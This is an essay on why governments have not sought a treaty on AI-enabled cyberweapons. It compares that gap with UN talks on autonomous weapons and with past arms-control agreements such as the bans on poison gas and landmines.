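No diplomatic forum clearly covers AI-enabled cyberweapons. The UN working group on cyber security that finished in 2025 had no separate mandate on AI. When the General Assembly discussed AI governance that September, it left out military uses, according to the Arms Control Association. UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on machines that kill people. Some governments also want to avoid overlap between forums, as Estonia and New Zealand told the new cyber forum in July 2026.

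National governments divide the subject in much the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, describes economic officials as thinking about productivity, national security officials about military advantage, and cyber specialists about whether AI makes misuse easier. No office has an obvious duty to propose a treaty that would affect all of them.

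This helps explain why progress has been slow, but not why governments refused. A government that wanted a treaty could have raised it in any of these forums, as France did when it took AI to the Security Council.

Diplomats also have limited time, and they have spent much of it on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi needed more than a year of negotiation to state that humans should control the decision to use them. Sullivan says Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to distance itself somewhat from its partner to agree. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler advised the president to start with nuclear weapons again and then move on to conventional ones. They included an AI cyberattack on the wrong target among the issues the two militaries should explore.

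Putting nuclear weapons first is reasonable, because a mistake with them would be much worse than one with cyberweapons. But an AI agent that strays into a missile-warning network could also cause a nuclear crisis, and a rule about who may launch missiles would not keep the agent out of that network.

Cuts to cyber diplomacy explain very little about why officials have not pursued a treaty. The State Department folded Painter's office into its economic bureau in 2017 and opened a larger cyber bureau in 2022, but it did not seek a treaty before the first change or after the second. A shortage of diplomats would slow a negotiation, but the policy of not negotiating is older than the cuts. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, calls for rebuilding the federal government's cyber capacity, mainly to counter Chinese hacking.

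### Why autonomous weapons got further

Diplomats have had more success with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and a year later governments began discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the level of support in the General Assembly. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to extend the discussions for two more years.

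The agreement was modest. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened text without a firm commitment, and News On Japan's *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement* treats the meeting as a failure. Even so, autonomous weapons have their own official talks and a working draft text, which Hiebert mentions, while AI-enabled cyberweapons have neither.

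Several of the usual explanations cannot account for this difference, because they apply to both kinds of weapon. Autonomous weapons also depend on software that inspectors would struggle to check, much of their technology has civilian uses, and the major powers are competing to build them. Hiebert reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to the military's use of AI.

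The harm from an autonomous weapon is much easier to picture than the harm from a cyberattack, which is usually less direct. A machine that decides to kill somebody raises an obvious moral question, and the UN Secretary-General has warned of "killer robots". But if a patient dies after ransomware closes an emergency department, doctors may be unable to say whether the delay caused the death. In 2015, Painter said of cyberwarfare, "You could argue that we haven't seen it at all."

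No coalition as large as the one opposing autonomous weapons has campaigned against cyberweapons. Some of the groups in that coalition had helped to win the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they had no products to protect. By contrast, one of the best-known proposals for a cyber treaty came from Microsoft, whose business it would have protected.

The groups also had a suitable forum in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states can add protocols, as they did when they banned blinding lasers. Governments had been discussing cyber security at the UN for longer, but Russia and the West spent much of that time arguing about the control of information, a kind of dispute that did not affect autonomous weapons.

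Spying is probably also part of the reason. A broad ban on hacking would take away one of intelligence agencies' main methods, while a ban on robots that kill without human control would barely affect their peacetime work. The campaign against such robots also began before autonomous weapons were in wide use, whereas states had already been breaking into one another's networks for years.

The same comparison suggests that a campaign on cyberweapons might win negotiations and the support of many smaller states, but not the support of the countries with the strongest hackers. After thirteen years, Russia and the United States still resist a ban on autonomous weapons. Support for voluntary principles has also fallen at a series of summits on military AI outside the UN. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit. Hiebert reports that only 35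 of the 85 countries at the next summit endorsed its document, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused.

Killer robots may also have drawn some attention away from cyberweapons. Dubber and Lazar complain that specialists in military AI have focused on lethal weapons in the physical world and largely ignored AI agents that spread through computer networks.

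### Whether it is too late

American officials have more often said that arms control for cyber operations or AI is unworkable or undesirable than that it is too late. Analysts who expect a meaningful agreement to take years, as CEPA does, come closer to saying it is too late for a treaty.

An agreement on AI-enabled cyberweapons would be early, measured in years. The first well-documented uses by states date from 2025, and governments have limited weapons that were much older.

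| Weapon | First large-scale use | Agreement | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899 declaration against gas shells | 16 years before | Did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1925 ban on use | 10 years after | The main powers did not use gas against each other in Europe in the Second World War, but Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan in China |
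| Chemical weapons | 1915 | 1993 ban on possession | 78 years after | Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years after | Nine states have them today |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Second World War | 1997 ban | More than 50 years after | More than 160 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China, and several European members have recently left |

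The history of chemical weapons suggests that an earlier agreement is not always better. The 1899 declaration failed even though it came before the weapon. The 1993 convention led to the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, but by then the Cold War had ended and most armies had little use for gas. Landmines were already in common use when most countries gave them up.

Software differs from these weapons in ways that do make delay more dangerous. Inspectors could watch chemical shells being destroyed, but nobody can confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a program. Negotiating the chemical convention took more than a decade. AI capabilities can spread from the leading companies to freely available models in months, and no treaty can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

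It is probably too late to keep existing AI cyber capabilities away from states and criminals, and a ban on possession may never have been practical, but governments can still limit their use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas when armies already had it, and many kept their stocks. Governments could ban cyberattacks on hospitals in the same way. They could also still agree on how developers should test and release future models.

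Waiting can make a technology harder to govern. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and experts to shape the technology before today's choices limit later ones. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can change a technology's course while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become difficult. In 2015, when Painter could say that cyberwar had perhaps never happened, a treaty might have seemed unnecessary. An official who now rejects one because the capability has spread may be right that possession can no longer be controlled, but officials will be able to give the same reason every year from now on.

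### Reasons, interests and habits

Objections to a treaty should depend on what it would ban. Doubts about counting algorithms or defining a weapon are well founded if the proposal is to ban all AI-enabled cyberweapons, but people who raise the counting problem against every proposal are repeating a conclusion they reached about a different one. A ban only on attacks against hospitals would instead raise doubts about attribution and enforcement, which officials have discussed much less when explaining their opposition to a treaty.

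In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis, who served as rapporteur for several of the UN expert groups on cyber security, writes that the United States has become "unaccustomed to negotiating formal agreements with its opponents". He sees little interest in formal agreements of any kind. If he is right, officials may be dismissing a cyber treaty partly out of habit, because they have so little recent experience of negotiating any treaty with a rival.

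Lewis also has serious reasons for caution. He thinks an agreement needs a shared fear, a shared wish to act on it and few participants. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave American and Soviet leaders that fear, and nothing similar has happened with AI. He warns that China might enter talks to slow down American companies. In earlier negotiations on conventional weapons, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A government could guard against that by examining the terms of each proposal, without refusing to negotiate.

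Competing with China on AI and keeping access to foreign networks can be legitimate interests, and a government may reasonably decide that they outweigh the benefits of a treaty. But they are mostly reasons to oppose limits on AI development and espionage. No American administration seems to have published an assessment of a ban that covered only attacks on civilian services, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected such a ban or never examined it separately.
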